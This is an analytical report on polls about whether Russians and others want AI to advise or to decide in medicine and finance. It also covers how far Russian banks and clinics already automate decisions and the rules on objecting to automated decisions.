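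Even so, the table makes it doubtful that 80% of Russians actively want AI's help. In the polls where people could reject AI, nearly half did, and the share who wanted it as a helper fell to between 26% and 44%. If Sber had offered "no AI at all" as an answer, many of the 80% would probably have chosen it, though how many is a guess. VTsIOM's July poll found only 9% opposed to using AI in principle, while 67% wanted it only in some areas and 19% everywhere. The people who would reject AI in medicine and finance must therefore come largely from the 67%.

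In the first column, fewer than one in ten people chose to let AI decide alone, whatever other options the poll offered. Other polls confirm this part of the Sber result more strongly than the rest.

### Whether Russians differ from people elsewhere

In an online poll published on 22 June 2026, VTsIOM asked Russians questions that Pew had put to Americans. The comparison covers only internet users in both countries. Russians were more likely to be enthusiastic about the spread of AI (21% against 10%), according to VTsIOM's *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* ("AI that worries (Americans) and inspires (Russians)", 2026). They were also more likely to rate its benefits to society as high (41% against 25%). The two countries were closer on the risks, which 52% of Russians and 57% of Americans rated as high.

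59% of Russians and 60% of Americans would not allow AI in governing the country, even though enthusiasm for AI was twice as high in one country as in the other. Governing a country is only loosely related to deciding on a loan or a diagnosis, and excluding AI from government goes further than reserving the final decision for a person. The question was worded the same way in both countries, so differences in wording can't explain why the answers agree.

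In CVVM's poll, 60% of Czechs also rejected any use of AI in decisions about how to govern the state. This is good evidence because the sample was sound. CVVM calls its panel probabilistic in *The Czech Public’s Perception of the Ethical Aspects of Meat Production* (2026), and it interviews some members online and others in person. CVVM noted under its results on presidential powers that 1,725 people over 15 took part in the January to February 2026 wave. Across the areas in the spring poll, Czechs mostly wanted AI either to assist people or not to be used at all, and few wanted it to work completely on its own. Of the foreign polls, this one comes closest to the Sber poll's distinction between AI advice and automated decisions.

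Another Czech poll, Ipsos' *AI jako premiér nebo starosta* ("AI as prime minister or mayor", 2025), asked about AI that manages people. More than half of Czechs would feel uneasy about AI in charge of surgical teams or newsrooms, 60% about AI in charge of air traffic and 72% about AI directing the use of weapons. The figure for surgery may be nearer to half than to VTsIOM's 82% because unease is milder than refusal. Václav Moravec of Charles University in Prague concluded from these results that people still want human control over whatever they consider very important, which was also Mavrin's conclusion in Moscow.

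A Greek survey produced a figure close to the Russian 80%, but its question was about how strictly to regulate AI, not whether AI should make decisions. The research organisation diaNEOsis commissioned the survey of 1,103 people aged 17 and over from 4 to 9 May 2026, partly by calling random telephone numbers and partly through an online panel with quotas. In diaNEOsis' *Τι πιστεύουν οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), or "What Greeks believe about artificial intelligence", 81.5% of those who had heard of AI chose very strict regulation to protect citizens over looser rules that would not hold back innovation. A government could regulate automated lending very strictly and still allow it, and could leave AI advice entirely unregulated.

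The same Greeks were quite willing to see AI used in serious matters. Given a choice between letting the police use it to recognise faces in cases of serious crime and never using it for that purpose, 80.8% would allow it. The Czech result on criminal suspects was similar. Neither result shows whether people would let the program decide whom to arrest, and most of them probably imagined a detective looking at the match.

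Polls in the United States and the Czech Republic also show reluctance to let AI decide, though their methods and wording differ. However, all the polls with questions close to Sber's come from Russia, Europe or North America. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, found the most optimism about AI in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in Europe and North America. People in Indonesia or Thailand might be more willing to let AI decide, but the Russian and American answers on government suggest that this can't be inferred from optimism alone.

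### Changes since 2021

A large majority wanted people to decide in both HSE's 2021 survey (85%) and Sber's 2026 survey (80%). The comparison doesn't show whether opinion moved towards AI or away from it, because one question was about tax websites and another about medicine. The direction also depends on whether Sber's total includes the 13% who would keep complex tasks for people, which would raise it to 93%.

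Repeated questions are a better guide, and VTsIOM asked one in 2023 and 2026. In both years, 67% of Russians thought AI should be used only in some areas of life. Support for using it everywhere went from 18% to 19%, and opposition in principle went from 11% to 9%. Changes this small could easily be chance. The question is about *where* people want AI used, so opinion on who should decide may have changed without affecting the answers. Still, the public's general view of AI's place barely changed over three years in which AI improved enormously and spread into daily life.

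Russians have become more demanding in some respects. The share who want labels on things made with AI rose from 69% in 2023 to 73% in 2024 and 77% in 2026. In Sber's laboratory study, the share who would choose a human over a chatbot grew from 61% in 2019 to 69% in 2025. With about 1,000 people in each round, a difference of more than about four points would be unlikely to arise by chance if the samples were random. Talking to a human employee is not the same as having one decide, but the trend does not support the idea that people lose interest in human contact as they get used to AI.

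Americans have followed a similar course over a shorter period. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers at Rutgers, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". Among daily users, 48% are worried about AI, nearly the same share as in the whole population.

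A slower change could still come from younger Russians, who were more open to AI in both HSE's 2021 poll and VTsIOM's 2026 poll on money. If they keep their views as they grow older, national openness to AI will gradually rise, but five years is too short for this to show. The effect would also be modest, since even if every Russian adult answered as people under 30 do now, only 17% would turn to AI for an important financial decision.

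## What Russians say they do with AI advice on money and health

Most Russian internet users already use AI. In VTsIOM's *Нейросети в нашей жизни* ("Neural networks in our life", 2026), 78% of internet users had used a neural network in the past year, up from 73% about six months earlier. Of those who had, 58% used one at least once a week, or about 45% of all internet users. VTsIOM polled 3,209 adults online from 25 to 27 June, with a margin of error of up to 1.7 percentage points, according to РИА Новости's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян использовали нейросети за последний год* (2026).

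People used Alisa AI, the search company Yandex's assistant, mostly to find information (71%) and to get advice on everyday problems (46%). These are presumably percentages of the assistant's users. The everyday problems could be ones unrelated to money or health, such as how to remove a stain. The surveys that do cover money and health come mostly from companies with something to sell.

### Money

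The state-controlled bank VTB surveyed 1,500 people aged 18 to 65 in November 2026 and published the results ahead of its investment forum. All of them lived in cities of more than a million people, according to Татар-информ's *65% россиян советуются с нейросетями по деньгам* (2026). The 65% in the headline combines 30% who regularly ask AI about money and 35% who asked at least once in the past year. Another 16% would like to start, and 15% have no plans to.

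Only 5% of VTB's respondents said they don't use neural networks, whereas 19% of internet users in VTsIOM's poll had no experience with them in the past year. Some non-users may have picked "would like to start" or "no plans" instead, but big-city residents under 65 probably use AI more than other Russians. The 65% is therefore likely too high for the country as a whole.

People asked AI to compare bank products (52%) and to explain financial terms and news or help choose a savings account (42%). About a third used it to plan a budget, a quarter to check an offer for signs of fraud or choose a loan, and a fifth to get advice on shares, bonds and funds.

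More than half of the AI users had followed the advice at least once, according to Newslab's *Опрос: больше половины россиян обращались к нейросетям за советами по личным финансам* (2026). Of those, 40% consulted a financial specialist first. The other 60% make up at least 30% of the users, or about a fifth of all respondents if "users" means people who had asked about money. Some of them may have checked the advice another way, such as on a bank's website.

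VTB also reported that over 60% of participants rechecked AI's answers and that nearly half then turned to a specialist. The 60% probably refers only to people who had asked AI about money. If it referred to all 1,500 people surveyed, more than nine in ten of those who had asked would have rechecked the answers, which would be a surprisingly high share. If it refers only to those who had asked, up to four in ten of them never rechecked an answer.

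According to Newslab, a third of the people who had acted on AI's financial advice said they had made money from it. This was the most widely repeated result. Чикало (2026), in *65% россиян обращались за финансовыми советами к ИИ*, put the earnings at more than 20,000 roubles. One version of the article's title credited them to "every third Russian", but the people who made money were about 11% of all respondents, since 65% had asked AI for advice and just over half of those had acted on it. Half of the people who acted said they had saved money, 13% noticed no change, 6% were waiting to see and 1% had lost money.

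Even the 11% doesn't show that the advice was good. Anyone can earn interest by opening a savings account without AI's help, so we would need to know how much more these people earned than they would have otherwise. The 1% who lost money looks too low, because a person who took a mediocre deposit on AI's advice lost the difference between that and the best one available, but would only report a loss if he knew about the better deposit.

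CNews' *RW+: 30% российских пользователей ИИ совершали финансовое действие по совету нейросети* (2026) reports that 30% of AI users in a survey of Russians by the marketing group RW+ had taken a financial step on a neural network's advice. The study also analyzed answers from eight neural networks and discussions on social media. Its survey result roughly agrees with VTB's. VTB's "more than half" appears to cover only people who had asked about money, and those who acted on the advice were about a third of everyone in its survey.

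RW+ advises companies on how to appear in AI answers, so it benefits from a high figure, which makes that advice more valuable. The other part of the study gives customers a reason to check the answers they get. Well-known banks appeared often because their brands are strong, but in five of eight product categories, the brands mentioned most often were not the ones the neural networks recommended most.

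### The jump from 19% to 60%

Russian Standard, another bank, reported a much larger change. The share of Russians who trust AI to plan their personal budget rose from 19% to 60% in a year, Коммерсантъ reported, citing TASS. The bank surveyed about 2,000 of its own clients.

The same article reports that 40% of clients don't use AI for financial questions, down from 81% at the start of the year. The remaining 60% and 19% match the two headline figures exactly, so those figures are almost certainly the shares who use AI for *any* financial question, including what a word in a contract means. Trusting AI to plan a budget is a much stronger claim. The period is also unclear, since "in a year" and "since the start of the year" mean different periods in November.

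A real threefold rise in under a year would be surprising. Over the same period, interest in AI among the bank's clients rose only from 77% to 82%, and VTsIOM found a similarly small rise in AI use. People who already used AI could have started asking it about money, but the jump could also come from a change in the question or in the choice of clients, and the bank's published figures don't rule that out. The 60% is more believable than the rise because it is close to VTB's 65%.

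### Health

The figures for health are even higher. Almost 85% of 1,250 people surveyed by Kubiki, a health platform owned by the insurance broker Mains, said they had asked a neural network about their health in the past year, Коммерсантъ reported in December 2026. *Почти 85% россиян обращались к ИИ по вопросам здоровья* (Сергеева, 2026) reports that they most often wanted an assessment of symptoms or test results.

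This figure can't be right for Russians in general. VTsIOM found in June that 78% of internet users had used AI for any purpose, and the share who had asked about health must be smaller. AI use may have grown a little by December, but Kubiki's respondents were probably keener on AI, more concerned about their health, or both. The rest of the survey is more useful as a description of people who already ask AI about their health.

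Kubiki found that 48.8% of its respondents trust a doctor's recommendations more than AI's, 39.3% trust both equally and 11.9% trust AI more. AI's answers had contradicted a doctor's instructions for 26.9% and broadly matched them for 33%, while 25% had not compared the two. Kubiki also asked what people would do if AI disagreed with their doctor, and the table shows the answers that Коммерсантъ published. People could choose more than one answer about tests.

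| What AI tells the patient | What the patient would do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tests the doctor ordered are unnecessary | Get a second opinion from another specialist | About 30% |
| | Skip the tests | 19.4% |
| | Discuss it with the treating doctor first | 7.9% |
| The prescribed drug has a high risk of side effects, and safer ones exist | Discuss the risks or alternatives with a doctor | 39.3% |
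| | Change the drug without asking a doctor | 15.8% |
| | Stop taking the drug | 8.3% |

Pavel Ozerov, the head of the platform, described AI here as an "arbiter" that shows patients what to clarify with their doctor. That description fits the 39.3% but not the answers about tests, where more than twice as many people would skip the tests as would first talk to the doctor who ordered them.

Respondents were answering about an imagined situation, and people may be bolder in a questionnaire than with a real prescription. Skipping a test isn't always a mistake, since doctors do order unnecessary ones. But a patient usually can't tell whether AI is right that a test is unnecessary, and the AI may not have the doctor's reason for ordering it.

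Two surveys by Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail give a calmer picture. In June 2026, 48% of respondents named AI in medicine as the most promising technology of the future, CNews reported. The technology they already used was more ordinary, with 55% booking appointments online or using clinics' apps and 44% wearing smart watches or fitness trackers. The 48% figure reflects hope for AI in medicine and doesn't show how many respondents had described symptoms to a chatbot.

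The second survey, which CNews covered in August, asked what people do about a new symptom that isn't an emergency. Most often they wait for it to pass (43%) or look it up in a search engine (42%), and only 19% would go straight to a doctor. AI advice on health is therefore often an alternative to waiting or searching, rather than to a doctor's appointment. A patient who learns from a chatbot that her symptom needs attention may see a doctor sooner.

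### Trust in AI search answers

People who look up a symptom can also get AI advice they didn't ask for, because search engines now put AI-written answers on the results page. The agency Faves Communications surveyed 1,509 internet users in October 2026 and found that 68% trust such answers, up from 43% in 2025, CNews reported.

The 68% is the sum of three answers. The largest group, 35%, rely on an AI answer if it links to authoritative sources. Another 22% trust AI because it analyses a large amount of data, and 11% believe neural networks are unbiased and can't lie. A further 19% trust the answers only partly.

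Most of the 25-point growth in trust came from people who want to see where an answer comes from. Trust that depends on links rose from 18% to 35%, while the two less careful kinds of trust together rose from 25% to 33%. Asking for links is sensible if people open them. The agency also reported that the monthly audience of Russian websites fell by 29% in a year while the audience of Alisa AI in search grew by 18%. This suggests that many people read the AI answer without visiting a website, although websites can lose visitors for other reasons.

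Faves has a stake in this finding as well. Its founder, Yulia Tsareva, concluded that businesses should try to get into reputable media, a service that communications agencies sell.

### An American comparison

The clearest figure on health decisions comes from the United States. In a survey commissioned by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), a university hospital, 51% of adults said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. The research firm SSRS questioned 1,007 people from 16 to 20 January 2026. It used a probability sample with a margin of error of 3.5 points, a much better method than that of most of the Russian surveys.

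Respondents judged for themselves which decisions were important. In the same survey, 62% used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, 44% to explain test results or a diagnosis, and 25% to compare treatments or help choose one. Many of the "important decisions" may have been decisions not to seek care, which can be reasonable or dangerous depending on the symptom.

Only 42% of the Americans were open to AI as part of their health care, down from 52% in 2024. But 51% had relied on it for an important decision, so at least 9% had done so without being open to it in their care. Perhaps people object to AI in a hospital, where others control it, but not on their own phones, where they can ignore it. Russians who say AI should not decide but ask a chatbot about a blood test may be making the same distinction.

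### Does this contradict the 80%?

Asking AI for advice and following it are both consistent with the majority view in the Sber poll, because the person still makes the decision.

In VTB's survey, according to Newslab, 40% trust only themselves when making financial decisions, a third trust specialists at banks and brokers, and a tenth trust friends, relatives and AI assistants equally. Татар-информ wrote that 40% keep the final decision for themselves, which could wrongly suggest that the other 60% let someone or something else decide, when a customer who trusts her broker still decides whether to buy.

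Following AI advice without checking it is harder to reconcile with the view of the 80% that AI should advise, not decide. People presumably want a human to decide because a human can notice when the machine is wrong. Someone who copies a recommendation without thinking gives up that protection, even though they still formally make the decision. The surveys suggest that a substantial minority sometimes does this. In VTB's survey, about a fifth of respondents had followed AI's financial advice without first asking a specialist, and in Kubiki's, similar shares said they would skip tests or change a drug on their own. Doctors describe themselves as more careful, and 93% say they recheck AI's answers, Сергеева reported in October.

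If a fifth of Russians follow AI advice unchecked and 80% want AI only to help, the two groups could in theory be entirely separate. They would have to overlap only if their shares added up to more than 100%. If 51% of Russians had relied on AI for an important health decision without a professional, as in the American survey, at least 31% of Russians would have done so while also wanting AI only to help.

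Even that would not strictly contradict the Sber poll's 80% answer, which leaves open which person should decide. When a patient stops taking a drug on AI's advice, a person has still made the decision, though it was the patient rather than his doctor. This conflicts with the 80% answer only for people who chose it because they want a professional to judge their case.

Investors come closest to contradicting the view that AI should advise, not decide. Вести reported in December 2026 that 63.4% of investors in a study by the research company Frank RG and VTB's investment service already used AI in investing, and 19% were ready to let it manage their portfolio completely. That means letting AI buy and sell without approval for each trade, which only 2% accepted for important matters in the Sber poll. If the 19% refers only to investors who use AI, it is 12% of all investors. Investors are also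 a small group who are unusually confident about money, and those ready to hand over a portfolio have not necessarily done so. By contrast, only 9% in VTsIOM's poll on personal finance would turn to AI for important financial decisions at all.

### What records of behaviour would add

All the Russian surveys above depend on people remembering and describing what they did. People can especially easily overstate how much they check AI advice, because checking sounds responsible and can mean anything from reading the loan contract to asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. They may also not notice that advice influenced them, for instance if they read an AI answer in a search engine and later thought of the idea as their own.

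The sponsors also have an interest in the results. VTB and Russian Standard sell the products that people ask AI to compare, and both gain from looking modern. The results can mislead even if neither bank falsifies anything. A bank can survey its own clients and ask about benefits in more detail than about losses, and newspaper headlines can then overstate the findings.

Some records of behaviour exist. Servicepipe, a Russian cybersecurity company, counted requests to the websites of four large brokers in June 2026, according to ПРАЙМ. AI programs of all kinds made 6 million requests and private investors made 922 million, so AI's share was about 0.7%. Just over 2 million of the AI requests came from assistants answering users' questions. AI requests peaked between 16 and 21 June, while investors were waiting for the central bank's interest rate decision, which suggests that at least some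 of them were asking AI about something that mattered to them that week.

Many people could be asking AI about investing despite the 0.7% figure, because an assistant can answer from its training without visiting a broker's site, while an investor who checks his account produces many requests in a few minutes. Servicepipe also found that AI requests to brokers' sites had grown by 20% since January, partly because brokers were blocking fewer AI services. Server logs can't show whether anyone bought shares afterwards.

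Better evidence would link the advice to what happened next. With customers' consent, a bank could compare the questions they ask its AI assistant with their later transactions to see how often they followed its suggestions, how quickly, and whether they checked another source first. It could then compare their returns with those of similar customers who hadn't asked. Sber is well placed to do this because it runs both the accounts and an AI model. A clinic could do something similar with cancelled tests and unfilled prescriptions.

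Consent would be hard to get, because only 15% of Russians told VTsIOM that they would disclose their account transactions to get better recommendations, and those who agreed would not be typical. Researchers also could not tell from the records whether a customer who followed good advice had weighed it or simply accepted it. To detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, they have to give people some wrong advice.

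## Where AI already decides in Russian banks and clinics

At Sber, a program usually decides whether to approve a customer's loan application. On 12 November 2026, the day before the Sber poll opened, Herman Gref told investors that AI makes 99% of the decisions in the bank's retail business, ПРАЙМ reported. He expected the share for corporate clients to reach about 80% by the end of the year.

In medicine, AI mostly advises, because Russian law leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. This is what most respondents wanted, but banks, the other example in the poll's main question, already largely let AI decide.

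### How much Sber automates

Gref has given figures for this several times. The earliest figure in the table comes from Cyprus Mail's *Russia's Sberbank AI to make 60 per cent of corporate loan decisions* (2024), the February 2026 figures come from Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026), and the September plan comes from Агентство «Москва»'s *Сбер планирует выдавать кредиты физлицам только через ИИ с 2027 года*.

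| Date | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | All decisions on consumer loans, mortgages and car loans | 40% of loan decisions |
| February 2026 | 99.9% of all decisions | 75% on average, leaving out two products |
| September 2026 | 100% of loans, planned for the start of 2027 | 75% of loans, planned for the start of 2027 |
| November 2026 | 99% of retail decisions | About 80%, expected by the end of 2026 |

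The share for individuals probably hasn't fallen. The 2024 figure covered three kinds of loan, while the latest one covers the whole retail business. The September plan is the most precise, because Gref spoke of loans issued "without human involvement", which are automated decisions in the strict sense. If 100% is still a plan, employees presumably still handle a few loans to individuals.

For companies, 75% was described as already reached in February but as a year-end target in November, perhaps because the February average left out two products. AI's share of decisions can also differ from its share of the money lent. If a program approves eight loans of 5 million roubles and managers approve two of 500 million, AI has made 80% of the decisions but approved only about 4% of the money. Аргументы и факты reports that Sber has lent medium-sized and large businesses about 8 trillion roubles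 with the help of AI, but that total could include loans that a manager approved after reading a model's estimate.

Gref wants to go further. In February he said the bank was "moving toward eliminating people from all processes", and in November he predicted a fully autonomous organisation by the end of 2029, though with "managed autonomy". In September, however, he said he did not expect AI to replace the heads of companies in the next ten years.

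### From application to answer

Russian banks call their automated lending systems credit conveyors. According to CNews, a conveyor in corporate lending connects every stage from receiving and checking the application to scoring, approval and servicing the loan. It takes data from the bank's accounting system and from outside sources, and AI helps analyse the documents. CNews added that the quality of the decisions still depends on the data, the settings and the specialists.

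A scoring model then estimates how likely the applicant is to stop repaying. Suppose someone asks for 100,000 roubles. If she repays, the bank earns 8,000 after its own costs, and if she defaults, it loses 60,000. With a probability of default *p*, the bank breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × 8,000 = *p* × 60,000,

which gives a *p* of about 12%. A program using this rule would approve applicants below that line and refuse those above it. Real banks can also offer a smaller sum or a higher rate, but the principle is the same.

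People at the largest banks still develop the models, check them and decide when to put them into use, according to the Bank of Russia's *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), a consultation paper on AI in finance. They must also take part in decisions on complex products and large applications. In ordinary lending, then, people set the policy and the program applies it to each customer. Someone with an unusual but sound source of income may never reach an employee who could understand it if she applies for a small loan.

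### Other large banks

Sber is typical of the biggest lenders. The Bank of Russia looked separately at 12 systemically important banks, whose failure would endanger the whole system. Interfax's *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025) lists them, including VTB, Alfa-Bank and T-Bank. Eleven of the 12 use AI in credit scoring. In interviews, their representatives told the central bank that AI is close to 100% independent when scoring individuals and small and medium-sized firms. In such cases the banks have fully automated both issuing the loan and reviewing the decision.

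The central bank did not publish each bank's share, so these interviews can't show whether VTB automates as much as Sber. VTB's chief executive, Andrei Kostin, said AI had saved the group 15 billion roubles by November 2025, and he thought the figure could reach 50 billion within two years.

Smaller banks use AI much less. Only 24% of the banks in the Bank of Russia's 2025 survey used it regularly, and another 19% were running pilot projects. Over 90% of the financial firms surveyed had no process in which AI worked without people or with a high degree of autonomy. At a small regional bank, a loan officer may therefore still make the decision, but the biggest banks have the most customers.

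Few of those customers seem to want this. The Bank of Russia cited an October 2025 survey by the research centre NAFI in which 43% felt positive about AI in banking processes, but only 18% would trust it with money transfers and 12% with arranging a loan. The last figure is about applying for a loan, not approving one, but people who don't trust AI to handle their application are unlikely to want it to decide the outcome.

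### Suspicious transfers

Ten of the 12 largest banks use AI against fraud, where people don't have time to approve each case. Since July 2024, the law on the national payment system has required banks to check transfers for signs of fraud before sending the money. If the recipient is in the central bank's database of fraudulent transfers, the sender's bank must hold the payment for two days. A bank that lets it through has to refund the victim.

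Finding a name in a database doesn't require AI. Models are more useful for detecting less obvious signs, such as an unusually large payment at three in the morning. The Bank of Russia also described a possible system for investigating suspicious activity, in which one AI agent analyses the transaction, another analyses the customer's history, and a third writes a report with recommendations for an employee. This system would advise the employee, whereas the initial hold is an automated decision.

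A wrongly blocked transfer can do harm, such as when it was the deposit on a flat. But the delay is short, and except in the database cases, the customer can usually confirm the payment and send it. An applicant can't overrule a loan refusal in the same way. People who want a human to decide important matters could reasonably accept automated transfer blocks but reject automated loan refusals.

### The lenders' case

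Speed is the easiest benefit to see. Gref said the average decision on a company takes five to seven minutes, Interfax reported. A small business that needs to pay a supplier tomorrow will care more about that speed than about who made the decision.

Gref also said that losses on loans are 60% lower than with manual processes. This is the strongest number in the lenders' case, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which loans he compared. Employees now handle the large and complicated loans, which may be riskier whoever approves them. If he compared today's losses with earlier ones, the economy and the bank's lending rules may also have changed.

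A bank can also cut its losses by refusing more people. Some of them would have repaid, but loans the bank never made don't appear among its losses. To show that the program judges better than a loan officer, Sber would need evidence that the program approves at least as many applicants with fewer defaults. The program may well do so, since a model can learn from millions of past loans, while an officer can learn only from those she has handled.

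Gref also argues that AI is independent. A program gives two identical applications the same answer, and it doesn't favour a friend or take a bribe. But its mistakes are consistent too. A model that undervalues freelance income harms every freelancer who applies to the bank, not just those who see one particular loan officer.

Nobody knows how common such faults are in Russia. The Bank of Russia found that, of 91 financial firms using or testing AI, 66% had no special rules for managing its risks and 42% did not assess how risky each model was. Over 75% reported close to zero AI incidents, while a few reported thousands. Among firms that used AI regularly, 41% kept no record of incidents. The central bank concluded that firms differ on what counts as an incident. A refused applicant who suspects an error therefore has no known error rate to cite, and often the bank doesn't have one either.

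### Clinics

AI mostly advises Russian radiologists. Moscow began a large experiment with computer vision in its public clinics in 2020. A scan goes from the clinic to the city's radiology system, where a program marks suspicious areas and drafts a description. A radiologist examines the scan, corrects or rejects the draft, and signs the report. The system can also move urgent scans up the queue, which helps patients even when the radiologist ignores the draft.

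Moscow went further with mammograms, using AI to replace one of the two doctors who used to read each one. Since 2023, the city's compulsory health insurance has paid for a service in which AI does the first reading and a doctor does the second. Other regions have followed more slowly, under a federal programme that in 2023 required each of them to introduce at least one medical product with AI.

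A program ordinarily can't issue a diagnosis by itself, because the law on health protection (323-FZ) gives that task to the treating doctor. Moscow specialists have studied systems that would pick out clearly normal chest scans without a doctor looking at them. Using one routinely would need a change in the rules or an experimental legal regime, in which the government suspends particular requirements for a trial. There is a good argument for this, since most screening scans are normal and radiologists are scarce. The risk is that no doctor would see a tumour the program had missed.

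Unlike a credit model, a program that interprets scans or test results is a medical device. Its developer must register it with Roszdravnadzor, the federal health regulator, after technical and clinical trials. Since 2020 the Health Ministry has put AI software in the highest of its risk classes. Roszdravnadzor can still suspend a registered program. In November 2023 it suspended Botkin.AI, which analyses medical images, because of a possible danger to patients.

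This system does not cover general chatbots. Vedomosti reported in October 2026 that about a third of Russian doctors use AI, but a doctor who asks a chatbot about drug interactions is not using a registered device. She remains responsible for the prescription, even though no regulator has tested the chatbot's advice.

### The right to object

Russia restricted automated decisions long before the current wave of AI. Article 16 of the personal data law (152-FZ) prohibits decisions made *solely* by automated processing of personal data if they have legal consequences for a person or otherwise affect his rights and legitimate interests. Such decisions are allowed only if the person consents in writing, or if another federal law permits them and sets out how to protect him.

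An organisation that uses either exception must explain how it makes the decision and what the legal consequences may be. It must also let the person object, consider the objection within 30 days and tell them the outcome.

A bank can easily satisfy the ban by asking for consent when the customer applies. Someone who needs the money has little reason to refuse, and the article does not require the bank to offer her a human decision instead. It also does not require a person to consider her objection, so the bank could run the application through the same model again and send the same answer. The article concerns personal data, so it does not protect companies, and most of the corporate decisions that Sber automates fall outside it.

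The word "solely" leaves another gap. If an employee approves each refusal with one click, the decision is arguably no longer solely automated, so the customer loses even the right to object under Article 16.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a similar rule, allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. The contract exception makes it looser than the Russian article. But where a company relies on a contract or consent, the customer has the right to have a person intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder for European banks to avoid the rule by having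 an employee confirm the score.

### The central bank's code

In July 2025 the Bank of Russia tried to fill some of these gaps with an advisory ethics code for AI in finance, *Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025). The code recommends that firms let clients deal with an employee instead of AI, and that an employee review an AI decision if the client asks. It also recommends that firms disclose their use of AI to clients where it isn't obvious, and have staff oversee the decisions of high-risk systems.

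All of this is voluntary. Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026), a statement from May, confirmed that the regulator would keep to soft regulation and said that the market already follows the code. That claim is hard to reconcile with 2025, when the largest banks told the regulator that their review of ordinary loan decisions was fully automated. They may have meant routine rechecks rather than customer complaints, or they may have changed their practice since. If neither is true, the banks were not following the recommendation that matters most to a refused applicant.

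The regulator has a reasonable argument for going slowly, because firms can adapt recommendations to a chatbot, a fraud filter and a mortgage model, while one binding rule might suit none of them. It has also kept the option of making some compulsory if monitoring shows that firms ignore them. But until it does, a customer whose bank refuses a human review can't demand one under the code.

### The AI law of 2026

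Russia's first federal law on AI does little to help this customer. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July 2026, and President Putin signed it on 26 July, according to Вести. It was expected to take effect in September, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027, according to Известия' *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026).

The law regulates large foundation models, the kind behind chatbots. According to Агентство «Москва», the bill at its first reading defined them as programs that can do many different tasks and have at least a billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. A typical credit-scoring model is much smaller and has one task. If the final text kept that definition, the law doesn't cover most of the programs that now refuse loans.

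The main purpose of Russia's basic AI law is to promote Russian AI. According to Российская газета, it distinguishes "sovereign" models, built only from domestic components, from "national" ones, which may include open foreign components, and divides powers among the president, the government and the Bank of Russia. Its principles include human rights and freedoms, according to Открытые системы' *Путин подписал базовый закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a right to refuse AI or to have a person review its decision. Ведомости' *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) reported on 27 November that the digital ministry had since drafted a further package of documents, which also covers large foundation models.

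In October, Anton Gorelkin, first deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, called for a guaranteed review by a human specialist, according to RT's *Депутат Горелкин предложил защитить россиян от решений, принятых ИИ* (2026). His proposal suggests that people do not yet have this right. He named dismissals, loan applications and benefits as the most important cases. People would be told in advance that an algorithm was assessing them, and the review would take up to 30 days, the same limit as for an objection under Article 16.

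Gorelkin also wants to ban reviews in which a person merely agrees with the program. Specialists would have to write their own short justifications. This would formally prevent one-click approvals, although a hurried employee could ask a chatbot to write the justification.

Liability is still unsettled. If a model refuses a loan because of a faulty data feed, the fault could lie with the employee who approved the model, the bank, or the model's developer. The developer is often another company, since 68% of the firms in the Bank of Russia's survey used other companies' AI products. The Duma is considering a separate law to divide responsibility among the three. For now, a customer would probably complain to the bank, but she would struggle to prove what went wrong in a model she can't examine.

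### The safeguards respondents chose

The Sber poll asked what would raise people's trust in AI, and the table sets the four answers beside the rules.

| Safeguard | Bank of Russia's code (voluntary) | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| A live specialist at any moment | Access to an employee, and review by an employee on request | Banks must consider objections, but not necessarily through a person; in medicine, a doctor makes the diagnosis |
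| Reasons for AI's answers | Telling clients what they must do to get a favourable decision, unless this would make the AI less effective | Explaining the decision procedure and its consequences |
| Published results of independent checks | Firms' own quality checks and voluntary certification, with no call to publish | State registration of medical AI |
| Developers' openness | Full and reliable information on AI's risks and the conditions of its use | No general duty in Article 16 |

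The exception for explanations is broad. A bank could argue that applicants who know how the model works will learn to deceive it, which is sometimes true. But a bank can give useful explanations without revealing everything about the model. The Bank of Russia described a service that shows each customer the two factors that lower his credit rating most and suggests how to improve them. It uses SHAP, a method that calculates how much each piece of information raised or lowered a model's result. If one factor is a missed payment that the customer actually made on time, he can ask the credit bureau to correct the record.

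Banks seem to have gone further in providing a live specialist, the first choice of 37%, than in providing any other safeguard. In the central bank's survey, 88% of firms that used or were testing AI let clients switch from it to an employee. Some offered this openly. Others switched only clients who asked directly, and didn't make that option obvious. A third group told clients to write to customer support, which falls well short of letting them switch "at any moment".

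A customer who reaches an employee also won't necessarily get a new decision. To satisfy the 80% who don't want AI to decide, the employee would need access to the application, time to study it and the authority to approve the loan against the model's advice. Banks would have to pay for that time and would lose some of the speed and savings that led them to automate lending.

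## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

In most experiments, people who take AI advice and keep the final say decide better than people working alone. They usually do worse than the AI alone, at least when the AI is better than the person at the task. The arrangement that 80% chose in the Sber poll is therefore better than having no AI, but often less accurate than letting the AI decide.

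*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. This meta-analysis combines the results of 420 papers on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people working alone.

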